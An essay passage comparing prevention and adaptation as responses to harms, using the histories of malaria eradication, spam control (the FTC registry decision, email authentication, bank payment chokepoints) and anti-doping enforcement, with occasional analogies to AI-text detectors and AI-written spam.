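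Nobody knew how far other methods could go, because the malaria campaign had discouraged people from trying them. China later eliminated malaria from most of its territory by finding and treating cases through local health services, and spraying where needed. The planners of the campaign that eradicated smallpox also learned from the malaria programme, giving countries principles to adapt instead of fixed directives and continuing to do research. So the record in 1969 justified giving up on one method, and on quick success in Africa, but it provided little evidence about whether eradication was possible at all.

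The Assembly's decision was close to this. It recommended controlling malaria where eradication did not yet seem feasible, as "a necessary and valid step towards the ultimate goal". *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* notes that the Assembly never officially abandoned eradication. On paper, this was a sensible change of aim.

The failure came afterwards, because donors did not pay for the control that was supposed to replace eradication. UNICEF and other major agencies moved their money to general health programmes. *The Global Health System* puts international contributions for malaria control at under $20 million a year between 1975 and 1994. Severe epidemics broke out in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in the mid-1970s. Expensive insecticide and unusual weather contributed, so the cuts cannot explain all of the epidemics, but health services had much less capacity to respond.

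After the 1968 epidemic, Sri Lanka spent four decades controlling malaria, with an epidemic about every ten years. *Technical and operational underpinnings of malaria elimination from Sri Lanka* describes a steady decline from 1999 until the country recorded its last locally caught case in October 2012. WHO certified it malaria-free in September 2016. An official who declared elimination impossible after the 1968 epidemic would have been wrong, but it took more than 40 years to show it.

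### Does planning to adapt weaken prevention?

Some people oppose even discussing adaptation because they fear it will weaken prevention. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, a term from insurance. People take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it. A company that spends less on keeping intruders out because it has good backups still bears any losses that remain, so its choice is not moral hazard.

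The climate debate has tested this fear more than any other. For years many environmentalists treated adaptation as a distraction from cutting emissions. Al Gore, the former American vice-president, once agreed, but Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* records that he later told The Economist that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. In 2007 Pielke, Prins and colleagues argued in the *Nature* commentary *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* that the taboo could not last, partly because cuts in emissions take decades to affect the climate and people need protection from storms and floods sooner. According to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, they thought resilient societies and sustainable development would do more for people's future than emission cuts alone.

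This was a good argument for adaptation, but it left open whether adaptation would reduce support for cutting emissions. Several survey experiments have since tested that, and most found no such effect. *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) describes one in which people became more willing to reduce their own emissions after answering questions about adapting to rising seas. Another team ran five experiments in four countries and found a similar effect on attitudes in two of them, probably because hearing about sea walls makes the danger seem more real.

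Byfuglien and colleagues ran their own test on 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a video presenting cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, as a way to adapt to climate change. Others watched one presenting them as a way to limit climate change, and a control group watched neither. The adaptation video increased support for a national policy to cut farm emissions, while the other video had no significant effect. But neither video made farmers more likely to apply for the cover crop subsidy.

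There is more evidence of a trade-off when people have to divide a fixed sum. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) gave 2,182 Germans €10 each to split between cutting emissions and adapting within Germany. A stronger sense of near-term risks to Germany led people to give more to adaptation, while a stronger sense of long-term global risks led them to give more to cutting emissions. This is competition for money rather than complacency, but it matters for governments because their budgets are also limited. It also suggests that warnings about local disasters may do less for prevention than campaigners hope.

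The best evidence of moral hazard comes from insured farmers. VoxDev's *Climate adaptation* describes a field experiment in the Philippines in which insured plots lost 28 percent more of their harvest to pests and disease than the same farmer's uninsured plots. Farmers took no less care over typhoons and floods, which they could do little about. Moral hazard thus seems to depend on whether the insured person can control the risk.

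If the same holds for AI, planning to adapt is more likely to weaken some companies' efforts at prevention than to make the public complacent. A company that controls a risk may do less to prevent harm if it expects others to deal with the damage, like the AI company in the fraud example. Making such a company pay part of the loss would reduce the problem, and everyone could keep preparing.

Fear of moral hazard can also do damage. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* reports that when groups played games in which they had to prevent a simulated climate disaster, the expectation of moral hazard was itself enough to undermine their efforts. Some philosophers still think the danger is serious. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that relying on adaptation deters emission cuts and that countries should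 minimize their need for it. A country can put emission cuts first and still build sea walls, because it will need them if the cuts fail.

### Making either mistake correctable

People will sometimes choose wrongly between prevention and acceptance, so it helps to make the choice easy to revisit. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, described climate policy as a repeated process that combines emission cuts, adaptation and research, with the research reducing uncertainty and making later decisions easier. Unless a decision is irreversible, like publishing a model's weights, the people in charge can set a date to review it, agree on what evidence would change it, and keep the capacity to change course.

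A review date forces a decision even when nobody powerful wants one. Prohibition had no review date, and because it was part of the Constitution, its opponents needed the agreement of three-quarters of the states to end it. Repeal made later corrections easier by returning the choice to states and, in many of them, to local voters. By 1935 alcohol was legal in 2,120 counties and illegal in 991. Arkansas at first required local votes every two years, but a new law dropped the requirement in 1935.

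The timing of a review should depend on how fast the facts change. In 1967, the World Health Assembly asked for a re-examination of malaria eradication, 12 years after the campaign began. That interval would be far too long for AI-text detectors, which went from unreliable to accurate on undisguised text in about two years. A single early review can also mislead, because a policy's effects may fade, as Prohibition's did. A policy may therefore need one review soon after it starts and another once opponents have adapted.

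A trigger is evidence that, by prior agreement, reopens the decision whatever the date. Suppose a university stops using AI-text detectors because they wrongly flag too many students' work. It could commit to reconsidering them if independent tests find a false positive rate below one in 10,000, including on essays that students wrote themselves and polished with AI. Another university that keeps its detector could agree to suspend it if more than a few accusations a year are dismissed at a hearing. Agreeing on the numbers in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away unwelcome results.

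But managers can also let numbers replace judgement. WHO's experts suggested that a country might end full spraying when it had fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, later tightened to 0.1, and met targets for blood testing. They insisted that local experience should guide the decision, but managers quickly treated the figures as automatic thresholds. Sri Lanka's 17 cases, in a population of about 10 million, were far below either figure. But the case count didn't measure the risk of another epidemic, and the mosquitoes and climate that could produce one were still there. A trigger for stopping prevention therefore needs a matching trigger for restarting it, and someone with the authority and money to restart it.

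Capacity is the most expensive of these safeguards and the easiest to cut, because it seems wasted while nothing goes wrong. It includes trained staff, working equipment, surveillance and research on methods that have not yet succeeded. Organisations that prevent a harm badly can instead keep spending in the wrong places. Nájera and colleagues describe malaria programmes that became "self-perpetuating" and kept spraying the best-protected areas while other places had outbreaks. Money for capacity should therefore go towards detecting and responding to harm, not simply towards continuing last decade's operation.

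After its second success against malaria was certified, Sri Lanka kept up its surveillance of cases, parasites and mosquitoes to avoid repeating its earlier mistake, according to *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases*. *The first introduced malaria case reported from Sri Lanka after elimination* reports that travellers brought in 278 cases between 2013 and 2017. Health workers later found the first person to have caught malaria locally from an imported case. But *An Investment Case to Prevent the Reintroduction of Malaria in Sri Lanka* warns that foreign funding is falling and that politicians and health workers are losing interest in a disease they no longer see.

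## Spam: a nuisance that was contained but not abolished

In December 2003 the US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, a national law on unsolicited advertising email, or spam. Advertisers could still email people who had never asked to hear from them, but they could not legally forge the sender's details or write a misleading subject line. Every advertisement also had to include a working way to opt out.

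A few weeks later Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, made a much more ambitious prediction, telling an audience in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved," according to CBS News' *Gates*. One idea was to make the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message, which would hardly slow down someone writing to a friend but would take a lot of computing time for someone sending millions of messages. Gates also hoped for a way to verify senders and a system of tiny payments for email, according to CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*.

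Microsoft's own spokesman described a more modest goal in Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*, where he expected spam to fall to "a very manageable level" within a couple of years. By 2006, whether Gates had been right depended on which goal was used to judge him. The email security firm MX Logic counted 68 percent of all email as spam in 2005, down from 77 percent in 2004. Its chief technology officer told CRN that Gates had been wrong, and that filters treated only the symptom while everyone went on paying for them. The independent analyst Maurene Caplan Grey accepted that nobody would eliminate spam, but thought Gates had been right because filters had made it manageable.

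### Why a Do Not Email list would have failed

Congress had hoped to repeat the success of the National Do Not Call Registry, which barred telemarketers from calling the phone numbers Americans listed on it. By the end of May 2004, Americans had registered over 61.5 million numbers, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004). In a poll that February, 92 percent of those who had signed up reported fewer calls. In the CAN-SPAM Act, Congress told the Commission, the consumer protection agency that ran the phone registry, to plan one for email and explain any concerns. In June the Commission voted 5–0 to issue its report, which concluded that an email registry would not reduce spam and might increase it.

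The phone registry worked because most telemarketers were law-abiding businesses and billing records showed who had placed a call. In telemarketing fraud cases, the Commission often needed at most one legal demand for information to identify the culprits.

Email had no such records. To deliver a message, the sender's mail server gives the recipient's server its own name, the sender's and recipient's addresses, and the text. Only the recipient's address has to be true. Spammers forged the server name and the sender's address, and sent their messages through other people's computers, including home computers they had infected with viruses.

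One internet provider showed the Federal Trade Commission how hard this made enforcement. In 2003 it collected over 45 million spam messages in email accounts set up as traps, but could link only about 2.6 million to anyone. It identified 271 parties and had enough information to sue or warn just 91. Finding those 91 took about 12,100 hours of legal work, or 133 hours each, not including the costs of going to court.

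The Commission examined three kinds of registry. The simplest was a list of individual addresses that advertisers would have to remove from their mailing lists. A spammer could submit a million guessed addresses and learn that the ones the registry removed were real. The phone registry carried little such risk, because telemarketers could already find working numbers in directories or by dialling every number in turn.

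Spammers would value a list of real addresses even though an extra email costs almost nothing to send. The Commission explained that internet providers block computers that send too many messages to addresses that don't exist, so a list of real addresses helps a spammer's other messages get through. Even at one cent per address, a registry of 300 million addresses would have been worth $3 million.

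Companies that wanted to build the registry suggested protecting it by storing each address as a hash, a code that a computer can calculate from an address but cannot practically turn back into one. This would stop a thief from reading the list, but a spammer could still hash a guessed address and check whether it was there. The companies also suggested planting secret addresses that would receive email only if someone misused the registry. But a spammer checking guessed addresses would never guess the planted ones, so they would not reveal this misuse.

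A registry of domains, the part of an address after the @ sign, would have avoided this danger. An internet provider could have registered its domain to refuse spam for all its customers. But the big providers already prohibited unsolicited bulk email, and spammers ignored the prohibition. The Commission also pointed to Britain, which had required prior consent for marketing email to individuals since December 2003. Spam rose from 54.9 percent of British email that month to 60.1 percent the following April. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, since spam had been rising quickly before the law and might have risen further without it.

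The third possibility was to send advertising through an approved service that would remove registered addresses without telling the advertiser which they were. Spammers would have disguised their advertisements as personal mail. Sending all email through the service would have created a chokepoint, but a breakdown or attack there could have stopped the country's email. One of the three computer scientists the Commission hired thought engineers could avoid this danger, but he still advised against the service because the worst spammers would ignore the registry.

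The Commission therefore proposed to work first on authentication, a reliable way to check which domain a message came from. It would hold a summit that autumn to encourage companies to test and adopt a standard. If no single standard emerged, it could convene a committee to choose one that the government might make compulsory. The Commission would wait until authentication had been in place for a reasonable time before considering whether spam was still a serious problem and whether a registry could safely reduce it.

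The Commission's decision is a good model for judging whether prevention is feasible. It rejected a particular method under the conditions then, explained why the obvious repairs would fail, and described what would have to change before it reconsidered. It did not conclude that nobody could reduce spam. Its evidence had limits, because nobody had tried a registry and many of the people it consulted were marketers who stood to lose business. But the argument that spammers could use the registry to check addresses holds whatever the marketers' motives were, because it depends on how any such list works.

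### How filters and sender checks work

Filtering begins before a message arrives. The receiving server checks the connecting computer's IP address against a blacklist of known spam sources and can refuse the connection if it finds a match. If the server accepts the message, a filter examines its contents.

One common method, Bayesian filtering, learns from messages that customers have reported as spam. Suppose that half of all email is spam, and that the word "refinance" appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate email. A message containing it is 20 times as likely to be spam as not, which is a probability of about 95 percent. If the message also contains a word that is five times as common in spam, the odds rise to 100 to 1, assuming the two words occur independently. Adding a word that is ten times as common in legitimate email lowers the odds to 10 to 1. Spammers can therefore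 improve their chances of getting past the filter by adding words that are common in legitimate email.

A spam filter with too low a threshold causes false positives, as an AI-text detector does, and customers lose email they want. The Federal Trade Commission cited an estimate by Assurance Systems, an anti-spam company, that providers were blocking or filtering 17 percent of the marketing email that people had agreed to receive. Providers reduced these errors by keeping lists of approved senders and removing senders who drew too many complaints.

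Authentication gives a filter something firmer to go on. Email now uses three checks, two of which grew out of proposals that companies were already testing in 2004:

| Check | What the domain's owner does | What the recipient's server does |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail | Checks whether the server that connected is on the list |
| DKIM | Adds a digital signature to each message with a secret key, and publishes a matching public key | Uses the public key to check the signature |
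| DMARC | Publishes instructions for messages that fail the checks | Checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM |

DMARC is necessary because an email has two sender addresses, much as a letter can have one address on the envelope and another on the page inside. SPF checks the envelope address, but most people see only the "From" line. Without DMARC, a fraudster could pass SPF using their own domain while putting a bank's address in the "From" line.

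These checks show which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether the message is honest. A spammer can register a new domain and set up all three correctly, and a message from a hijacked account will usually pass. But the checks let a filter judge a domain by its past behaviour, because other people can no longer easily send mail in its name.

### Who pays for spam

By 2012 people were sending about 100 billion spam emails a day, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), although providers blocked most of them before they reached even a junk folder. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 that other people lost.

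According to an extract in the New Statesman, the costs include the time people spend dealing with spam, the important messages they miss because a filter has moved them to the junk folder, and the filtering itself. Providers also needed more than five times the server capacity they would have needed without spam. Much of the $20 billion was therefore the cost of managing the problem, but Rao and Reiley say the total would have been much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology.

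The ratio of 100 to 1 is approximate. It compares American costs with spammers' worldwide revenue, so including other countries' costs would make it larger. Spammers also have expenses, so their profit is lower than their revenue. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao (2012) described the same ratio as $100 lost for every $1 of profit. They estimated that it was three times as high as the ratio for car theft.

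Losses this large would justify a lot of spending on prevention that worked, under the cost model for weighing prevention against adaptation. Most spammers sent messages for money, and their small revenue also suggests that cutting it off would be cheaper than the enormous task of blocking 100 billion messages a day.

### A few banks behind most of the sales

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the spam business from the email to the delivery of the goods to find where spammers were most vulnerable. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and identified the sites that sold medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. They found just 45 sales organisations behind 69,002 domains, and most of these organisations paid independent spammers a commission to bring in customers.

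The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 received card authorisation and 56 went through to final payment. In one case, a network of hijacked computers had sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a domain registered in Russia and a website hosted in Brazil, and the payment page was in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

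Most parts of this chain were easy to replace:

| What the seller needed | Alternatives available | What a replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | Roughly 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| A web server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month |
| A bank to take card payments | Few banks willing to serve such sellers | Set-up fees, days or weeks of delay, and perhaps the money the old bank was holding |

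Levchenko and colleagues found that only three banks handled the payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in their study. They did not buy from every site, so this figure assumes that each sales organisation used the same banks throughout, as it nearly always did in their purchases. They proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served these sellers.

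In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission had also considered tracing payments, but as a way to identify spammers, and had found it slow and often futile. Levchenko and colleagues realised that a test purchase could identify the seller's bank, which could then close the seller's account without anyone needing to know who the spammer was.

Card companies and brand owners soon began to do this. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. Owners of medicine, software and other brands made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which could fine the seller's bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales organisations through two years of purchases and about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account a brand owner had complained about disappeared within 30 days.

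Losing an account did not always put the seller out of business. McCoy and colleagues examined the next purchase after an account disappeared. If there had been a complaint, the payment went through a different bank 69 percent of the time and failed 21 percent of the time. Without a complaint, the figures were 46 and 18 percent. So complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, which was expensive because the old bank might keep more than $1 million of their money.

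Complaints had much better results against sellers of pirated software than against pharmacies. After complaints, software sellers had no further successful sales in 38 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent without complaints. For pharmacies the figures were 13 and 18 percent, so complaints did not make failure more likely. Only 16 software accounts received complaints, but messages from the sellers themselves support the result. One seller wrote in an online forum that all the software programmes had closed.

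Persistence probably explains the difference. A large software maker complained about every seller it could find and then about each new account they opened. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and the pharmacies had more money to adapt. Some phoned new customers or asked for identity documents to keep out investigators, though this also drove away real buyers. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones, so that the brand owner had less to complain about, or told the bank that they sold groceries or cosmetics. A partial campaign could achieve little, as with fraud prosecutions that must cover all ten countries.

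Neither study measured whether people received less spam afterwards. Sellers who lost their accounts had less reason to pay for advertising, but spam that carries viruses or steals passwords doesn't depend on card sales. Still, the campaign prevented some of the harm by stopping the sales behind it, years after Gates's deadline for abolishing spam. Google (2015) reported that protecting users alone had led to an arms race in which criminals kept adapting, and counted the campaign among the successes of attacking the business behind online abuse.

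The law against deceptive spam stayed in force throughout. Few spammers obeyed it at first, and MX Logic estimated that only 3 percent of unsolicited commercial email complied in March 2004. But prosecutors and internet providers could use the law to sue the spammers they could find.

### Large providers and AI-written spam

Authentication took much longer to spread than the Commission had hoped. In 2006, CRN found that neither Microsoft's system nor Yahoo's had broad acceptance. The decisive push came from the largest email providers. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that from February 2024 they would require bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, offer an easy way to unsubscribe, and keep complaints low. Google applied these rules to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer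 email in May 2025, and that November Google began to reject more of the messages that broke its rules.

In 2004 the Commission thought the government might eventually have to make authentication compulsory. Instead, a few companies were able to require it themselves, because so many people used their services that no serious advertiser could risk losing access to those users.

Spam had helped give them that power. A large provider sees more spam, gets more reports from users and can spread the cost of filtering over more accounts. Reiley and Rao found that these economies of scale had contributed to the concentration of email in a few companies. That concentration creates a useful chokepoint, but a charity or small business can lose contact with many of its supporters or customers if one company's filter wrongly blocks it. Small internet providers had worried in 2004 that they couldn't afford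 to support several competing standards. Managing spam has therefore taken away some of the independence that email once gave to anyone with a server.

AI has made it much easier for spammers to vary their messages so that filters don't recognise them as bulk mail. Spammers were already doing this in 2004, but a language model can now write a different message for every recipient. The security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing about half of the spam the company detected. The commercial filter in the university phishing experiment missed nearly all the emails, but those were personalised, and ordinary bulk spam may be easier to catch.

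Better writing helps spammers less against checks that don't examine the text. A spammer still needs domains and computers that providers do not already distrust, and a merchant who sells through spam still needs a merchant account at a bank. Phishers who steal passwords or redirect payments have no merchant account to lose, so a campaign like the one against pirated software would not work against them. But they need an account to receive stolen money, and a bank can freeze it.

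## Doping: a ban that stayed while enforcement became management

Doping is the use of prohibited drugs or methods to improve performance in sport. Like the American law against deceptive spam, the ban on doping has stayed in force even though many people break it. The rule has become stricter, and only some of the enforcement methods fit the common claim that sport has moved from prohibiting drugs to managing them. If the claim were also true of the rule, doping would be a precedent for accepting a harm.

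### A stricter rule and more flexible enforcement

Governments and the Olympic movement set up the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999, and its World Anti-Doping Code took effect in 2004. WADA can prohibit a substance that meets two of three criteria: it may improve performance, it may endanger health, or its use violates the spirit of sport. Athletes are responsible for anything a laboratory finds in their bodies, whether or not they meant to take it. The standard ban for a serious first offence rose from two years to four in 2015.

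Bans are still heavy. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that the world marathon champion received a three-year ban in November 2026 after admitting to using EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. A new version of the Code takes effect on 1 January 2027, although more than 60 countries have not finished preparing for it, according to Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026).

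WADA's president, Witold Bańka, told delegates in November 2026 that "we will never eliminate doping from the sports totally". He compared doping to crime and added that "of course, we need to fight it". WADA has accepted that some doping will continue, but it still disapproves of doping and has kept the ban.

The best example of management comes from cycling in the 1990s, when riders were using EPO and no laboratory could detect it. In 1997 the UCI, cycling's governing body, set a limit on haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. The limit was 50 percent for men and 47 percent for women. Too many red cells thicken the blood and can cause clots, so the UCI kept riders above the limit out of races for two weeks on health grounds, without accusing them of doping. EPO remained banned, but in practice riders could use it if they stayed under the limit. Laboratories began testing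 for EPO itself a few years later.

Therapeutic use exemptions offer a different kind of flexibility by letting an athlete take a prohibited drug for a medical condition, such as insulin for diabetes. Doctors must agree that the athlete needs the drug, that no permitted treatment would work, and that the drug will do no more than restore normal health. The exemptions are meant to keep the ban from denying sick athletes treatment, though athletes can abuse them.

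### How the biological passport works

Cycling introduced the athlete biological passport in 2008, and WADA adopted it for other sports the following year. The passport records an athlete's blood or urine measurements over several years. Testers use it to look for the effects of doping, so they can detect doping after the drug has left the body.

One important measure in the blood passport is the OFF-score:

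OFF-score = haemoglobin − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, is measured here in grams per litre, and reticulocytes are young red cells. An athlete who normally has a haemoglobin of 150 and 1 percent reticulocytes scores 90. After a course of EPO he has too many red cells, so his body makes far fewer new ones. If his haemoglobin is now 165 and his reticulocytes have fallen to 0.36 percent, his score is 165 − 36 = 129. Taking blood out to reinfuse later lowers the score at first, because the body makes new cells to replace the lost ones.

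A score of 129 might be normal for someone else. The software therefore starts with the range expected for similar people, given factors such as sex and altitude, and narrows that range with each sample from the athlete. It flags results that a clean athlete with the same history would produce less than 1 percent of the time.

With thousands of athletes, a 1 percent error rate would produce many false accusations, as it would for a detector of AI-written essays. So a flag only starts a review. An expert examines the profile without knowing whose it is, and two more join if the first suspects doping. WADA's procedure requires all three to agree that doping is the likely explanation, and to consider the athlete's own explanation before a case goes ahead.

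Athletes can still evade the passport with small doses. In 2011 Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small, frequent injections of EPO for up to 12 weeks, and the software flagged none of them. But an athlete who keeps to small doses gets less benefit and probably runs less risk. The passport therefore works partly like the old haematocrit limit, except that each athlete has a separate limit and faces a long ban for exceeding it.

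### How much doping the tests miss

Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023 and found prohibited substances in 0.80 percent of them, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. The rate was 0.75 percent in the French agency's testing programme in 2024, according to AFLD's *Activity Report 2024* (2025), and 3.6 percent in India, according to National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report*. A high rate may mean more doping or better choices about whom to test and when.

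*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of athletes at the 2011 World Championships in South Korea that aimed to find out how much doping these tests miss. The survey let athletes admit to doping without incriminating themselves. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or "no" and could not tell which question it answered.

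They could still work out the total. About a third of the athletes should have received the birthday question, and half of those should have answered "yes". In fact 45.8 percent of all 1,202 athletes answered "yes", so the share who had doped was about

(0.458 − 1/3 × 1/2) ÷ 2/3 = 0.44

The published estimate is 43.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 48 percent. Only 0.5 percent of biological tests at the championships were positive, according to the University of Tübingen.

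The survey estimate depends on athletes having followed the instructions. It is too low if dopers lied, and too high if hurried athletes pressed "yes" without reading. To check for haste, the researchers removed the fastest 30 percent of answers, which lowered the estimate to 31 percent. Removing more made little difference, so they concluded that at least 30 percent had doped. If the true figure were only 20 percent, honest answers would have produced 30 percent "yes", and about 23 percent of all athletes would have had to press "yes" regardless of the question to produce the observed result.

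The main criticism comes from a second survey of the same athletes, analysed in *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022). Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. The survey put doping at 21 percent, with a confidence interval from 10 to 33 percent. It also included a check on the answers: one athlete in 16 should have chosen the option "0 or 5", whether or not they doped. About 13 percent chose it, twice the expected share, and the researchers estimated that nearly a third of athletes had not followed the instructions. They noted that most similar surveys put doping between 0 and 25 percent.

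Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the second method undercounts. At another event, that method put dietary supplement use below 9 percent, whereas other studies of elite athletes find about 70 percent. Athletes had to keep the count in their heads and may have lost track. When the researchers allowed for this, the same answers gave a doping rate of about 37 percent. The supplement figure gives good reason to distrust the lower estimate, but it doesn't show that the higher one is right.

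Blood samples provide evidence of doping that doesn't depend on athletes' honesty. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* estimates that 18 percent of endurance athletes at the 2011 championships had manipulated their blood.

| Evidence from the 2011 championships | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological tests | 0.5% positive | Substances detectable in the samples |
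| Blood profiles | 18% | Blood doping by endurance athletes |
| Survey counting true statements | 21% | Any knowing doping in the past year |
| Survey with two possible questions | 44%, or 31% without the fastest answers | Any knowing doping in the past year |

These figures measure different things, but even the low end of the confidence interval for the lower survey estimate is about 20 times the share of positive tests. The figures are also old, and Ulrich and Cléret's team warns that they do not show how common doping is today. The blood estimate for the 2013 championships was 15 percent, which is not a statistically significant fall.

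### Why testing leaves some doping

Game theory offers an explanation for why some doping persists. In an inspection game, one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for a check. Suppose an athlete gains G by doping successfully and loses P if a test exposes it. The agency tests a share t of athletes, and each test catches a doper with probability d. Doping pays if

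td < G ÷ (G + P)

If the gain is $100,000 and the loss is $300,000, doping pays whenever the chance of detection is below 25 percent. If a test catches half of the dopers who take it, the agency has to test at least half of all athletes to deter doping.

But tests cost money. Suppose each costs C, and the agency values catching a doper at V. If a share x of athletes dope, testing is worthwhile only if

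x > C ÷ (dV)

At $500 a test and $10,000 for each doper caught, that share is 10 percent. If fewer athletes doped, the agency would save money by testing less, and doping would become worthwhile again. If more doped, the agency would test everyone, and doping would no longer be worthwhile. The two sides are in balance when 10 percent of athletes dope and the agency tests half of all athletes.

A harsher penalty does not change the amount of doping in this model. If the loss doubles to $600,000, the agency needs to test only 29 percent of athletes, but 10 percent still dope. If better tests catch 80 percent of dopers, the share of athletes who dope falls to 6.25 percent.

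A real agency can do better by fixing its testing plan in advance and keeping to it. In the example, a firm commitment to test slightly more than half of the athletes would deter them all. But real athletes differ, and a few can gain millions from doping. Some also use drugs that laboratories can hardly detect. If a test has only a 10 percent chance of catching a doper, testing everyone once still leaves the chance of being caught well below the 25 percent needed to deter them.

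The chance of detecting an unknown drug may be zero. *The Olympics and harm reduction?* describes THG, a steroid that a secret laboratory designed for doping. Anti-doping laboratories learned of it only when a coach sent the American agency a used syringe. Eliminating the last cases would therefore cost far more than catching the first, which is why Becker expects some crime to remain.

Who does the testing also matters in the model, because a host country may place a low value on catching its own stars, and a lower V means more doping. In June 2026 a WADA working group recommended that host countries' agencies no longer choose whom to test at major events, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026).

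By storing samples, the agency increases the chance of detection, because an athlete who dopes today could be caught by a test developed later. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* counts 61 weightlifters whose samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics tested positive years later, 34 of them medallists.

### The case for permitting safe drugs

If sport cannot stop doping, it could permit some of it. Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton made the best-known case for this in *Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport* (2004). Their argument can be set out in five premises:

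1. Testing cannot stop doping, because winning pays well and the chance of detection is small.
2. The failed ban does harm. Honest athletes lose to cheats, and cheats choose drugs that are hard to detect instead of drugs that are safe.
3. Drugs do not spoil an otherwise equal contest. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won Olympic gold medals in the 1960s, had inherited an unusually high red cell count. Others can legally raise theirs by sleeping in low-oxygen tents.
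4. Choosing to improve oneself is part of the spirit of sport.
5. The main legitimate reason to restrict a drug is therefore that it endangers health.

They conclude that adult athletes should be free to use drugs that are safe enough, and that officials should test athletes' health. A cyclist with a haematocrit above 50 percent could not race, whether the cause was EPO, altitude or genes.

The evidence shows that testing does not eliminate doping, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that testing doesn't reduce it much. Nobody knows how many athletes would dope without a ban. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no more doping in high-risk sports than in others and suggests that heavier testing in the high-risk sports may be the reason. However, athletes may have under-reported their doping.

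Critics also worry about athletes who would rather not take drugs. Under a ban, they lose to some competitors who cheat. If drugs were legal, nearly all their competitors might take them, and anyone who wanted to win would have to as well. If a drug improved everyone's performance equally, the ranking would not change, and they would all have taken the health risk for nothing. A defender of legal doping can correctly reply that elite athletes already face pressure to train in dangerous ways, but that is a poor reason to add another danger.

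A health limit would also need policing. Cyclists learned to keep their haematocrit just below 50 percent and to dilute their blood with salt water before a check. A rider whose natural level was 40 could raise it much more than one who started at 48. Haematocrit is unusually easy to measure, whereas heart damage from steroids may take years to appear. Athletes would gain by exceeding whatever limit officials set, so the inspection game would continue. Still, a limit can prevent the most dangerous doses even if athletes cheat to get close to it.

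The last disagreement is about the meaning of sport. Every sport forbids some efficient means of winning. A marathon runner, for example, can't take a bus. *Ariarne Titmus on Enhanced Games* (Frodyma, 2026) reports that the Olympic swimmer made a similar point by joking that athletes on drugs might as well "put fins on". Medical evidence cannot settle whether a drug is more like hard training or a pair of fins. If people disagree about that, one solution is to hold separate competitions.

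### The Enhanced Games

The first large competition to permit doping openly, the Enhanced Games, took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. Of its 42 athletes, 39 competed on drugs and three said they had taken none. Athletes could use only drugs that American regulators had approved for medical use. Most winners received $250,000, and the bonus for beating a world record was $1 million.

Only one athlete, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a record. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, in a type of suit that ordinary competitions prohibit. Nobody can say how much the drugs contributed. Drug-free athletes won both 100-metre sprints, the men's in 9.97 seconds against a world record of 9.58.

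The results are a poor test of whether the drugs work, since many competitors were past their best and most leading athletes did not compete. They are an even poorer test of safety, because some harms take years to develop. The company behind the event also sells performance products, so it had a financial interest in making them look safe and effective.

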